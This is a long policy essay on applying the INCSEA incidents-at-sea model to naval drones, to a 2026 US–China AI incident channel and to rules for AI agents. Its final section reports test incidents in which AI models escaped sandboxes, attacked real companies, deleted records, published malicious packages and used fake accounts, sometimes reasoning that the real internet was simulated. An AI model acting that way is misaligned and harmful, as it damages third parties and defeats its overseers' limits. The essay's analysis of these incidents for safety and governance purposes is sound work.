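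Even with a crew aboard, the collision would have been a clearer violation than the fuel dumping. INCSEA requires pilots to use "the greatest caution and prudence", and flying into another aircraft plainly breaks that rule. But its ban on dropping hazardous things protects ships and does not mention aircraft, as the FAS summary shows, so an American complaint about the fuel would have had to rely on the general duty of caution.

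INCSEA covered the Su-27 pilot's conduct but not the drone. The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities has the opposite problem. Its text in the United Nations Treaty Series (1990) defines aircraft as any military aircraft, with no mention of a crew, so it covers drones. But it deals with border crossings, lasers, jamming and special caution areas, and the pilot did none of the things it restricts.

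Russia had already agreed to close this gap in its 1986 incidents-at-sea agreement with Britain. The two countries signed amendments in Moscow on 27 May 2021, two days after the American and Russian navies held their annual review there. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol of amendments to the Agreement* (2021) removes the word "manned" from the definitions. It also extends the ban on dropping things to cover aircraft, and forbids deliberate jamming and any use of lasers that could harm people or damage equipment.

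The protocol also requires ships to make radio contact when they come within two nautical miles of each other by day, or three at night or in poor visibility. They may still come closer, so this is not the kind of distance limit that the United States refused in 1972. It avoids the worry that captains would treat a number as permission to come that close, because a ship that crosses the distance has to make contact but has not broken a rule by crossing it.

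The protocol was not in force when the British government presented it to Parliament in June 2021, and it could take effect only after both countries gave written notice. Norway and Russia have signed similar changes to their agreement, extending it to remotely operated craft and banning harmful lasers, according to High North News' *Norway and Russia Sign Updated Agreement on Security at Sea*. Evidently, two governments can agree on the wording of such rules without much trouble.

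A better-drafted agreement would probably not have saved the MQ-9. CNAS concedes that confidence-building measures were unlikely to prevent the collision, since a state can break an agreement if it wants to. Russian pilots had flown within an estimated thirty feet of the USS Donald Cook, even though it had a full crew and was covered by INCSEA. Covering the MQ-9 would have helped afterwards, because American officers could have cited a specific article to the Russian attaché.

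### Gaps in the Pacific rules

Shugart finds the same problem in the texts that China has accepted, starting with the definition of a warship. The 2014 US–China memorandum on encounters defines a military vessel by referring to the law of the sea convention and to CUES, and Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* notes that these references seem to exclude uncrewed craft. According to RSIS (2024), this is because a warship must legally have a crew under military discipline. IIHL's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (2022) gives the standard definition of a military aircraft in the law of naval warfare, which also requires such a crew.

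Lawyers have not settled the question. *From technology to law*, an article on sea drones, reports that they dispute what "manned" means, so a navy could try arguing that a craft steered by a crew on shore qualifies. Some doubt that a craft with nobody aboard is a vessel, and Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* points out that the law of the sea convention never defines that word. One answer may not suit every craft. RSIS notes that sea drones range from one metre long to more than fifty, and it would be odd to give a floating sensor the same status as a submarine hunter the size of a patrol ship.

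INCSEA may cover larger uncrewed ships as naval auxiliaries. It defines an auxiliary by the flag a ship is authorized to fly, so the US Navy might bring an uncrewed ship under the agreement by authorizing it to fly that flag. Russia could object that the negotiators had tankers in mind.

A craft that is not a warship has no protection against mock attacks, but it also has no duties, so a navy could send an uncrewed boat to block a carrier without breaking the 2014 memorandum. China can already use its maritime militia in much the same way. The memorandum's rule against boarding or salvaging the other side's vessels without consent also seems not to cover such craft, so either side could claim that it was free to take a drone it found at sea.

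The rules also leave a gap in communication. When a carrier signals its plans to a ship with nobody aboard, either a distant operator has to receive the message over a data link or software has to recognise it and respond. Shugart warns that uncrewed craft may not carry radios for the usual frequencies, and that CUES has no provision for communicating with them. He wants the two sides to agree on working frequencies and on a way to announce that a craft has "gone rogue" and is no longer under control. The rules of the road already have a signal for a ship that cannot manoeuvre, two red lights one above the other at night, and a similar signal for lost control seems easy to add. But a craft whose software has failed may not detect the failure and show the lights.

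The memorandum's list of forbidden acts was also written with human victims in mind. It discourages shining lights at a ship's bridge or lasers at its personnel, but does not mention blinding a drone's cameras, interfering with its systems or jamming the link to its operator. These acts are more dangerous for an uncrewed craft, because a drone without working cameras or a link to its operator may hit something. The 1989 agreement between Washington and Moscow covers this better than the memorandum between Washington and Beijing, because it restricts jamming that could damage equipment, whether or not people are on board.

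The COLREGs pose a different problem because they assume a crew throughout. They require a lookout at all times, which Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* cites as a precaution that an unmanned vessel by definition cannot take. That reading may be too strict, since an operator watching cameras might count as a lookout. But Shugart lists several other subjects that need amending, including lights and sound signals, distress signals, the role of the ship's master and the responsibility of a remote operator.

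The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, is working on a code for autonomous ships. In early 2024 it planned to introduce a voluntary version in 2025 and a binding one in 2028, according to CNAS. Under the plan it set out in 2025, it would instead adopt the voluntary code in May 2026 and bring the binding one into force in January 2032.

The code is for merchant ships, but the delay also affects navies. In one of Shugart's options, the United States and China would extend their existing texts to uncrewed craft with a few small changes, promise to follow current international guidance as far as practicable, and wait for the revised rules. That is a reasonable stopgap for a short wait, but binding rules are not due until 2032, so the two navies would have to work out more of the details themselves.

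### What the other side can check

INCSEA worked partly because a crew could see and photograph a violation. CNAS tries to preserve this advantage by separating the facts a rival can check about an uncrewed craft from those it cannot, and advises governments to write rules about the facts that can be checked.

A rival can check a craft's position, speed, lights, markings, and routine behavior around other ships. It can sometimes see whether the craft carries weapons. It can also compare the craft's broadcasts with its own radar readings, so a drone ship that transmits a false position risks being caught.

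In a crisis, an observer cannot tell whether software or a person is steering an uncrewed craft, because the same craft may be steered by either. The observer also cannot see the rules of engagement programmed into the software, such as whether the craft will fire if a ship comes within 200 yards. The study warns of a further danger, that a navy may deliberately provoke a drone to learn about its programming or its operators' training from how it responds.

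This is why Shugart treats remotely piloted and autonomous craft alike. A rule that applied only to autonomous craft would lead to accusations that nobody could settle. Founders Pledge, the charity whose fund paid for part of the project, adds that the distinction may not last, because many remotely piloted craft will probably switch to autonomous control when an enemy jams their communications.

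The approach fits INCSEA well, since the 1972 agreement regulated visible acts and did not require either navy to reveal its captains' orders. *AI and International Stability*, an earlier CNAS paper, makes the same point about machines, whose behaviour can be observed without access to their code.

A drone's good conduct on ordinary days is less reassuring than a captain's. A navy can install new software on a whole class of craft at once, and months of good conduct won't reveal a rule of engagement that nobody has triggered yet. But software can also make faults easier to correct. When the Soviets complained about how American aircraft joined up with their bombers, the US Navy had to change what its pilots did. With drones, it could correct the same fault in every craft with one update, and the other side could watch to see whether the behaviour stopped.

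Ownership is a more awkward problem than the other things observers cannot check. According to the study, an observer may not be able to tell which state controls a drone, since several countries buy the same models, or whether a company is operating it for a navy, as Saildrone did for the US Navy in the Persian Gulf. INCSEA's complaints procedure relied on a ship's flag to identify the state responsible. If Chinese officers photograph a drone behaving dangerously but cannot show that it is American, they have good evidence of a violation but no government to send it to. Rules about visible markings would help, though only with operators who want to be recognised.

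### A crisis in 2030

CNAS tested Shugart's proposals in a Washington exercise run by Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution. The Pentagon had just announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. The participants included serving and former American officials, senior officers, academics, diplomats and experts from leading AI companies.

The scenario was set in 2030. China was holding live-fire exercises around the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, and the United States had sent a carrier group to support the Philippines. Both had many uncrewed craft in the area, and war seemed close. The organisers split the participants into groups and asked each how the crisis might develop, depending on which confidence-building measures the two countries had already adopted.

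The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refuses them or accepts and then ignores them. Shugart told Breaking Defense that Washington would give up little, because it would probably program its craft to behave that way anyway. Accidents also become less likely when even one side behaves predictably. In the article, he warns that China may be suspicious of rules the United States has written first.

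According to Shugart, the exercise also indicated that the measures may be ineffective in a full-blown crisis. One or both sides might set them aside so they could use uncrewed craft to apply pressure without risking lives. He still thinks the rules are worthwhile because, in normal times, they may prevent an incident that would start a crisis.

These judgements come from a group of experts in Washington, so they are useful evidence of what such people expect but weaker evidence of what a Chinese commander would do. The finding about crises is plausible, partly because Shugart's proposals allow for it. Under the American declaration, the United States would reserve the right to suspend the measures at any time. The most ambitious version of a deal with China would let either side exempt its uncrewed craft for as long as it liked, except from a ban on carrying nuclear weapons. INCSEA has no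 such exemption, and its rules still applied when the navies met during the war of October 1973. A rule that either side can quickly suspend will be easier to negotiate, but it offers little reassurance in a crisis.

### The proposed autonomous incidents agreement

Shugart's project grew out of the "international autonomous incidents agreement" that Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), modelled partly on INCSEA. They worried that a machine follows its programming even when it no longer fits the situation, whereas a human captain can follow an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". They wrote that the most advanced AI could not understand such broad guidance. The best language models now can, but a commander still cannot foresee everything an autonomous craft may do among hostile ships.

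The paper also discusses prize law, which regulated how ships could attack and seize one another in wartime. Its early forms date from the twelfth century. A ship at sea was then out of its government's reach for weeks, so the rules had to be clear enough for a captain to apply alone. Horowitz and Scharre think autonomous craft need rules for much the same reason.

They suggest several clauses for the agreement, along with separate measures that could accompany it or that a country could adopt alone.

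| Proposal | Problem it addresses | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the road for autonomous craft | Nobody can tell whether a strange manoeuvre was intended | States may defect if the rules make their craft less useful |
| Sharing information about deployments in disputed areas | Surprise meetings | It reveals where a navy is operating |
| Military consultations, perhaps with a hotline | An incident can grow while governments work out what happened | China has often suspended such contacts |
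| A declared "shoot-second" posture | A machine may mistake harassment for an attack | Nobody outside can inspect the programming |
| Markings that show a craft's level of autonomy | The other crew does not know whether a person is in control | A marking is easy to fake or misread |
| Areas closed to autonomous craft | Unplanned meetings in the most dangerous places | These are the places where states dispute ownership |

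The shoot-second posture would not have helped the MQ-9. It lets an autonomous craft fire only after being fired at, but the Russian pilot dumped fuel on the drone and hit it with his own aircraft. If programmers count a deliberate collision as an attack, the drone may open fire over an accident, and if they don't, anyone can ram it without being fired on. A human captain can decide such cases on the spot, but a programmer has to decide them months earlier, without knowing the circumstances.

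Horowitz and Scharre want rules that states have an interest in keeping, and they cite the rules for submarines as a warning. Prize law in effect required a submarine to surface before seizing a merchant ship, which made it easy to sink. Unrestricted submarine warfare replaced these rules in the First World War.

Collision-avoidance rules look sound for large, expensive uncrewed craft, which no navy wants to lose, but much weaker for cheap ones. The United States and the Soviet Union kept to INCSEA partly because both had valuable ships at risk. A navy that builds thousands of drones and expects to lose some has less to fear from a collision than an opponent operating a frigate.

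In *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* (2023), Lauren Kahn, then at the Council on Foreign Relations, put more weight on what happens after an accident. Kahn argued that states have no established procedure for an incident involving an autonomous system, and need a framework that helps them settle responsibility and gives them ways out of a confrontation. INCSEA's history favours this emphasis, because its complaints channel has a better record of stopping harmful practices than its rules have of preventing deliberate ones.

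Kahn thought the time was right because militaries were starting to use the technology but had not yet settled its final form. Three years later, no government appears to have signed such an agreement. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, still describes it as something states could make, mainly as a forum for sharing information about deployments. He mentions one related step, a political declaration on responsible military use of AI that sixty countries have endorsed. The declaration sets out general principles but no rules for encounters between drones and warships.

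Senior Colonel Zhou Bo of the Chinese military called in 2020 for confidence-building measures with the United States that would include military AI, and cited INCSEA as an example. Slow progress on such measures is not unusual. INCSEA was signed four years after the first American proposal, and the Soviets agreed to talk only after the Ark Royal collision. No collision with a drone has yet alarmed the United States and China in the same way.

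### Is it safer to lose a machine than a crew?

Shugart thinks that may be a good thing, because losing a drone causes less anger than losing people, so rivals can push each other during a crisis and still back down. He calls this use of drones a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder. He also accepts that it may lead to more clashes, including what he calls "bloodless violence". Strategists call this a stability-instability paradox, in which whatever makes a large war less likely can make small fights more common.

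The cases so far support him about individual losses. The EP-3 collision of 2001 killed a Chinese pilot, and China detained the American crew. No one was killed or detained in the Black Sea collision, and the United States protested and released a video. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not have been proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But he had come close to ordering it, which suggests that the loss of a drone could still lead to a deadly response.

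Cold War incidents killed crews without leading to war, so removing the crew may affect the risk of war less than it seems. It probably has more effect on whether a pilot attacks the aircraft. Samuel Bendett, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses, told C4ISRNET that Russians who followed American drone flights near Crimea were angry that there had been no visible response, and that this anger was bound to erupt "sooner or later". Hitting an MQ-9 was a way to respond without killing an American crew. Russian pilots have also harassed MQ-9s over Syria.

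People can still die in these encounters if, for example, a fighter pilot misjudges a pass at a drone and collides with it. Over the Black Sea, the pilot was the only person in danger. CNAS expects encounters between crewed and uncrewed craft to be at least as likely as those between two uncrewed craft, and thinks the stakes may be higher because one side has people aboard.

The argument for the half-rung also depends on each government knowing roughly how the other will react to losing a machine. Baker (2025) thinks uncrewed craft make this harder to judge, and warns that a clash may "unexpectedly ignite" if the attacker misjudges what the other side is willing to do in return. Shugart's own study lists a state's reaction to losing a drone among the things nobody can verify, because it depends on intentions that may change. A commander who rams a drone assuming that machines don't matter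 is therefore guessing. The amendments that Britain and Norway negotiated with Russia would reduce this uncertainty, because they treat dangerous conduct towards an uncrewed aircraft as a violation in its own right.

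## What have the United States and China agreed about AI incidents?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. This is the closest the two governments have come to an INCSEA for AI, but the text they have published on it is only a few sentences long and contains no rules about how AI should behave.

### From nuclear weapons to AI incidents

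An earlier and much narrower statement came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It covered only that decision, not the intelligence and warning systems that shape what a president believes when he makes it, and it set up no contact between officials. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) sees the statement echoed in Beijing's later wording on AI.

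On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York. The Americans proposed a dialogue in which each side would notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Bessent said the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. The AI talks were part of a round of trade negotiations, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive.

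The two countries were quarrelling about AI at the time. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, reports that on 8 September three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the output of someone else's model. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, had also ruled out discussing American controls on chip exports. The commentary describes the channel as a hotline for crashes that does not address the race, a description that would also fit INCSEA.

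The agreement came during Xi's state visit to Washington later that week. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a fact sheet released late on 25 September, announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council confirmed both the next day but called the technology AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two versions, which otherwise nearly match.

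"Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text does not use it. The difference is probably harmless as long as Washington uses the term for AI in general. It could cause trouble if an American official later decided that an ordinary chatbot's mistake was too minor to be a "super intelligence" incident.

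Washington also set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plan on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. He also expected them to have a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.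 China's public summary does not list these subjects, so they may be only what the Americans hoped to discuss.

### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The readout attributes no remark about AI to Trump and does not mention military AI, the dialogue or the incident channel.

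The statement about military AI comes from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that both leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use it, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). There appears to be no joint text. A longer quotation in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) adds that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". These two commitments do not quite match. A patrol drone that fires on a small boat without human approval would break the first but perhaps not the second, because one shot may not be a major action. Over a week later, neither government had explained how the pledge would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

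It is unclear whether the dialogue due in November took place and, if so, what it settled. By 17 November the two governments had not announced a date for it. A week later, after the leaders had met, Gilad Abiri still described it in the Chinese magazine Caixin as scheduled for that month. Abiri argued that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system.

### How the channel compares with INCSEA

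| Feature | INCSEA | The AI channel, from public statements |
|---|---|---|
| Defined incidents | Collisions, damage and other incidents at sea, with a list of banned acts | No definition. American officials have spoken of "serious" incidents and threats to national security |
| Rules of behaviour | Yes, for captains and pilots | None |
| Professional counterpart | Naval attachés, and admirals at the annual review | Bessent led the American side of the talks, but neither government has said who will staff the channel |
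| Duty to report | Each navy informs the other's attaché | Bessent expects swift notice, but the published texts set no duty or deadline |
| Regular review | Every year | One further exchange promised, with no stated duty to go through past incidents |

The two governments have agreed on paper to have a channel and to meet at least once more. Any other terms are either missing or known only from one American official's description. The day after the summit agreement, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported the same gaps.

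The missing definition matters more for AI than it would have for ships in 1972, because a collision at sea is easy to recognise. Huxiu's commentary cites a count by CLTR, a British organisation, of 1,664 cases of AI systems escaping control up to August 2026, including 306 in July. If governments reported all of these, the serious alerts would be hard to find, but a government that decides for itself what is serious can leave out whatever embarrasses it. According to Huxiu, the two sides had not settled who would decide what counts as a serious threat, and China did not want the Americans to set the threshold alone.

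Even a well-documented incident can be hard to classify. During an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that individual records had been accessed. Had the service belonged to a Chinese ministry, the Chinese government might have seen an American intrusion, and the US government a company's accident that was already over. A channel between the two governments would be valuable in such a case, but they would first have to agree that the incident warranted using it.

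Chinese officials seem to know that the two countries still lack shared definitions and reporting rules. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), cites a person involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said that time had been short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. It calls for them to agree first on what a major risk is and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They would then set rules on which events to report, how quickly and with what information, and on what happens when a government fails to report one. It argues that, without reports, the two sides will never collect enough cases to see how the risks are changing.

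INCSEA's annual review served much the same purpose. The Chinese account also calls for sanctions, which INCSEA did not have, and for more countries to have a voice in AI governance, a change the United States is likely to resist given Kratsios's warning.

The channel also differs from INCSEA in its choice of officials. A navy that received a complaint under INCSEA could question its own captain and change its own procedures. A Treasury official who receives an alert about an American model will probably have to call a company, and an alert about a military system will have to go to the Pentagon. Huxiu reports that no office on the Chinese side had clearly taken responsibility for the channel. The Soviet Navy protected INCSEA partly because dealing directly with the Americans brought it prestige, and no agency in either capital has an obvious similar stake in this channel.

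### The Chinese ship that US forces nearly boarded

On 18 September, two days before Bessent met He, CNN cited four anonymous sources in reporting that US forces had come close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East earlier in the year. American intelligence indicated that the ship was carrying components related to nuclear weapons, and the military prepared to intercept it, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The intelligence was wrong. An analyst had used a chatbot to assess information about the cargo, and officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026).

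In Huxiu's more detailed retelling, the analyst worked for US special operations forces, and the chatbot's report said the ship was taking the components to Iran, with which the United States was then at war. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled when a senior analyst reread the report and rejected it. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said they were not aware of the matter.

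Huxiu's commentator thinks the CNN story led to the channel but admits that neither government has connected the two. The dates alone are weak evidence of a link. Two days is a short time to prepare a proposal for a foreign government, so the Americans had probably planned it already. Officials who had known about the ship since the spring may still have had it in mind when they planned the proposal.

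If the channel had existed that spring, it would have required nothing of the Americans while they still believed the report. They thought they had found a smuggler and did not know that an AI incident was under way. They also had an obvious reason not to tell Beijing that they were about to board a Chinese ship.

Once the senior analyst had caught the mistake, Washington knew that a chatbot had nearly led it to use force against a Chinese crew. This might fit Bessent's description of a serious incident involving a country's own models. But the published texts don't explicitly cover near misses, and reporting this one would have meant admitting to a planned boarding that China apparently knew nothing about. If the foreign ministry's answer was candid, the Americans had said nothing to China for months. China would have had no clear duty either, except perhaps to confirm that it had received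 the message.

The channel would have been most useful if the boarding had gone ahead. The Chinese government would have seen armed Americans on a cargo ship and had no reason to suspect that a chatbot was involved. It would have protested through its diplomats and perhaps its military. The US government could then have used the AI channel to explain the mistake and send evidence. Whether this eased tensions would have depended on which Chinese officials received the message and whether they believed it. A government that had boarded the ship deliberately could also blame an AI error, so the explanation would be more convincing from officials who had already reported smaller mistakes honestly.

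A copy of INCSEA would not have prevented the boarding either. Its 1973 protocol protects merchant ships from mock attacks, but INCSEA has no rule about what evidence a navy needs before boarding one. Chinese sailors who photographed the boarding party would still have had no way to see the false report that sent it. The check that worked took place inside the American military. A pledge to keep humans involved would not have added that check, since people were already involved at every stage and the pledge would have been met even if the boarding had gone ahead.

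### Is the channel worth having without rules?

Lonergan argues that the dialogue and the channel are confidence-building measures, not arms control, and would judge them by whether they make the two rivals more transparent to each other. They do not slow either country's AI development or change the balance of power between the two, and they have no means of verification or enforcement.

This is a sensible standard. INCSEA had no enforcement either, yet it seems to have made encounters safer, so a lack of enforcement is a poor reason to dismiss the channel. However, INCSEA was binding and gave officers written rules they could hold the other side to. In 1983, when American admirals told the Soviets to stop interfering with the search for the Korean airliner, both sides already knew what the agreement required. An American official calling Beijing about a runaway AI model would have no such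 rules to cite.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, puts more weight on contact itself. Its paper *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), published shortly before the White House released its fact sheet, argues that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". INCSEA's history supports this. By the 1983 search, the two navies had met every year for a decade, and some of the officers knew each other. One exchange in November, even if it took place, would not create that familiarity.

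Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, sees the same ambition in the September summit as a whole. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang thought the summit's emphasis on working-level contact, military talks and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", and so less dependent on the two leaders' personal relationship. This is a reasonable reading of the aim, but an institution for AI would need staff and a schedule beyond November, and neither government has published plans for either.

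Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, is more worried about what happens when an alert arrives. According to EconoTimes, he argues that the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The alert could even add to the confusion. If Washington warned that an American model had escaped into Chinese networks, Beijing would have to decide whether the warning was honest or cover for an operation. The two sides have no agreed next step, such as sending technical logs or naming an engineer to call.

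The call may also go unanswered. China has repeatedly suspended military contacts when relations were bad, and nothing published obliges either side to keep the AI channel open in a crisis. Shared criteria could not force a government to answer, but a duty to acknowledge an alert within, say, an hour would make silence a clear breach. Without that duty, the caller cannot tell whether the other side is refusing to talk, still looking for the right official or hiding something.

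Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even these. These exchanges would let officials learn who responds and how quickly while little is at stake.

Placing the AI channel alongside the trade talks may help it survive, because Bessent and He have reasons to keep meeting that have nothing to do with AI. Their contact might continue through a military quarrel that shut down the line between the defence ministries. But the channel could also end if the trade talks collapse. The trade truce was due to expire in January 2027, and although the leaders agreed in Shenzhen to maintain it, the United States had tightened its limits on AI chip exports to China just before they met, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at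 Third Summit* (2026).

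## What would encounter rules for AI agents and their operators contain?

Many of the computers an AI agent works on belong to someone other than its operator. The agent reads websites, logs in to services, installs other people's software and sends messages. Companies run agents all day, so contact between one company's agents and another's systems has become routine, as contact between the American and Soviet fleets did in the 1960s. No visible act marks the start of "use". An agent looking up a company's opening hours and an agent about to try passwords on its systems may both begin by requesting a web page.

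Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that its models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. Like the collisions at sea, these encounters were incidents because nobody in charge had decided that they should happen.

### The test incidents of 2026

Before AI companies release a model, they test how well it can hack. In the usual exercise, known as capture the flag, the model has to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and find a hidden piece of text. The testers remove the safeguards that normally block hacking so they can measure what the model can do. The exercise is therefore safe only if the model cannot reach real systems.

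On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used an unknown flaw to get out of a closed test environment. They had then reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A month later OpenAI conceded that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Anthropic responded by searching the records of about 141,000 of its own test runs. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, describes four incidents, the earliest from January. In each, Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside tester's environment had left a connection open.

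Claude Opus 4.7 had a fictional target that shared its name with a real company. In four runs it attacked the real company, downloading user data and deleting records. It noted in its reasoning that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it. An unreleased research model broke into another company's systems, worked out that they were real and stopped. Its stopping may have been luck, because it usually continued when Anthropic re-ran the episode from earlier points. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

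Anthropic is most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the public source of most Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, whose database the model then entered. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It had then concluded that the internet it was using was simulated, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

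Anthropic's judgement of these events became harsher over six weeks. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, treated the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September, Anthropic had found two faults in the models: recklessness, and biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. When researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 episode with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers found no sign that it tried to conceal anything or had a goal beyond the exercise.

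Meta said on 5 August that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, the firm running the test, which had also run the tests in which Claude got out. On 18 September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, also in a test run by Irregular. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google believes the model caused no damage, stopped once it recognised that the companies were real, and was not misaligned. The stop counts in the model's favour, but Google's verdict should count as provisional because Anthropic first reached a similarly mild one and dropped it after running experiments.

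Anthropic told Irregular and the three organisations it then knew about on 27 July, three days after finding the incidents. It had trouble reaching one of the three, and the other two had noticed nothing. Google also contacted the companies whose systems its model had entered. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google confirmed the incidents publicly only after The Wall Street Journal had reported them, although Irregular says it had notified the relevant AI companies in late July.

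On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had connected it on purpose, so a connection left open by mistake does not explain this case. The model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

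### INCSEA translated for agents

| Subject | INCSEA | A rule for agents and operators |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Warships carry the marks of their nationality | An agent that acts outside its operator's systems carries a label naming the operator, which others can check |
| Keeping clear | Ships do not hinder the other side's formations or flight operations | An agent uses only the systems it has permission to use and does not disrupt other people's work |
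| Mock attacks | No aiming weapons at a passing ship | No attack tests against a live system without its owner's consent |
| Hazards | Notice, usually three to five days ahead, of dangerous actions such as missile firings | Notice of hazardous tests to the services they could affect |
| Signals | Agreed signals that need no common language | One standard message that stops an agent and another that reaches a human |
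| Complaints | Naval attachés | A staffed contact point at each operator |
| Review | A yearly meeting between the navies | A regular meeting at which operators raise each other's incidents |

There has been some progress in identifying agents that browse the web. An operator can sign each request cryptographically, and the website can check the signature against the operator's published key. In 2025 the internet company Cloudflare promoted a standard for this, Web Bot Auth, and OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposed identifiers for individual agents and ways to link an agent to a person or company responsible for it. Signing is voluntary, so a website learns little from an unsigned request.

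Signatures would also have been missing from the July cases, because nobody signs traffic that is not supposed to leave a test environment. To cover accidents, the operator would have to add the signature where the test network connects to the outside world, even if it expects no traffic there. That would still fail in some cases. Mythos 5 registered an account through a free email provider and acted under that name, and a signature on its web requests would not have appeared on the package it published.

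*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contains the best existing model for keeping clear. It describes practices that Anthropic asks every organisation to follow when testing Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Tests should run without internet access by default, and testers should verify this before each test. Every prompt should list which systems are in and out of scope. Testers should also confirm that the task can be solved, because an agent that cannot reach its target often looks for another way to finish.

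The prompt should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the claim is false, a model that finds evidence against it may conclude that the evidence is fake. The instruction applies whether the internet is real or simulated.

Anthropic follows these practices and has resumed outside testing under them. Google says its tester has changed its procedures, and Irregular has promised a paper on best practice. These steps fall short of a common standard. Before the incidents, the companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures, and a source told Sabin that this left each side with different expectations of how the tests would run.

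The ban on attack tests against live systems partly exists already. Professional security testers get the owner's permission first, and computer-crime laws punish people who break in without it. But those laws generally require intent to break in, and in July nobody had that intent. A rule between operators could apply regardless of intent, as INCSEA's ban on aiming a ship's guns at another ship does. The rule could still permit some tests with a live connection. Anthropic still allows for some, provided that it and the tester can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its declared scope.

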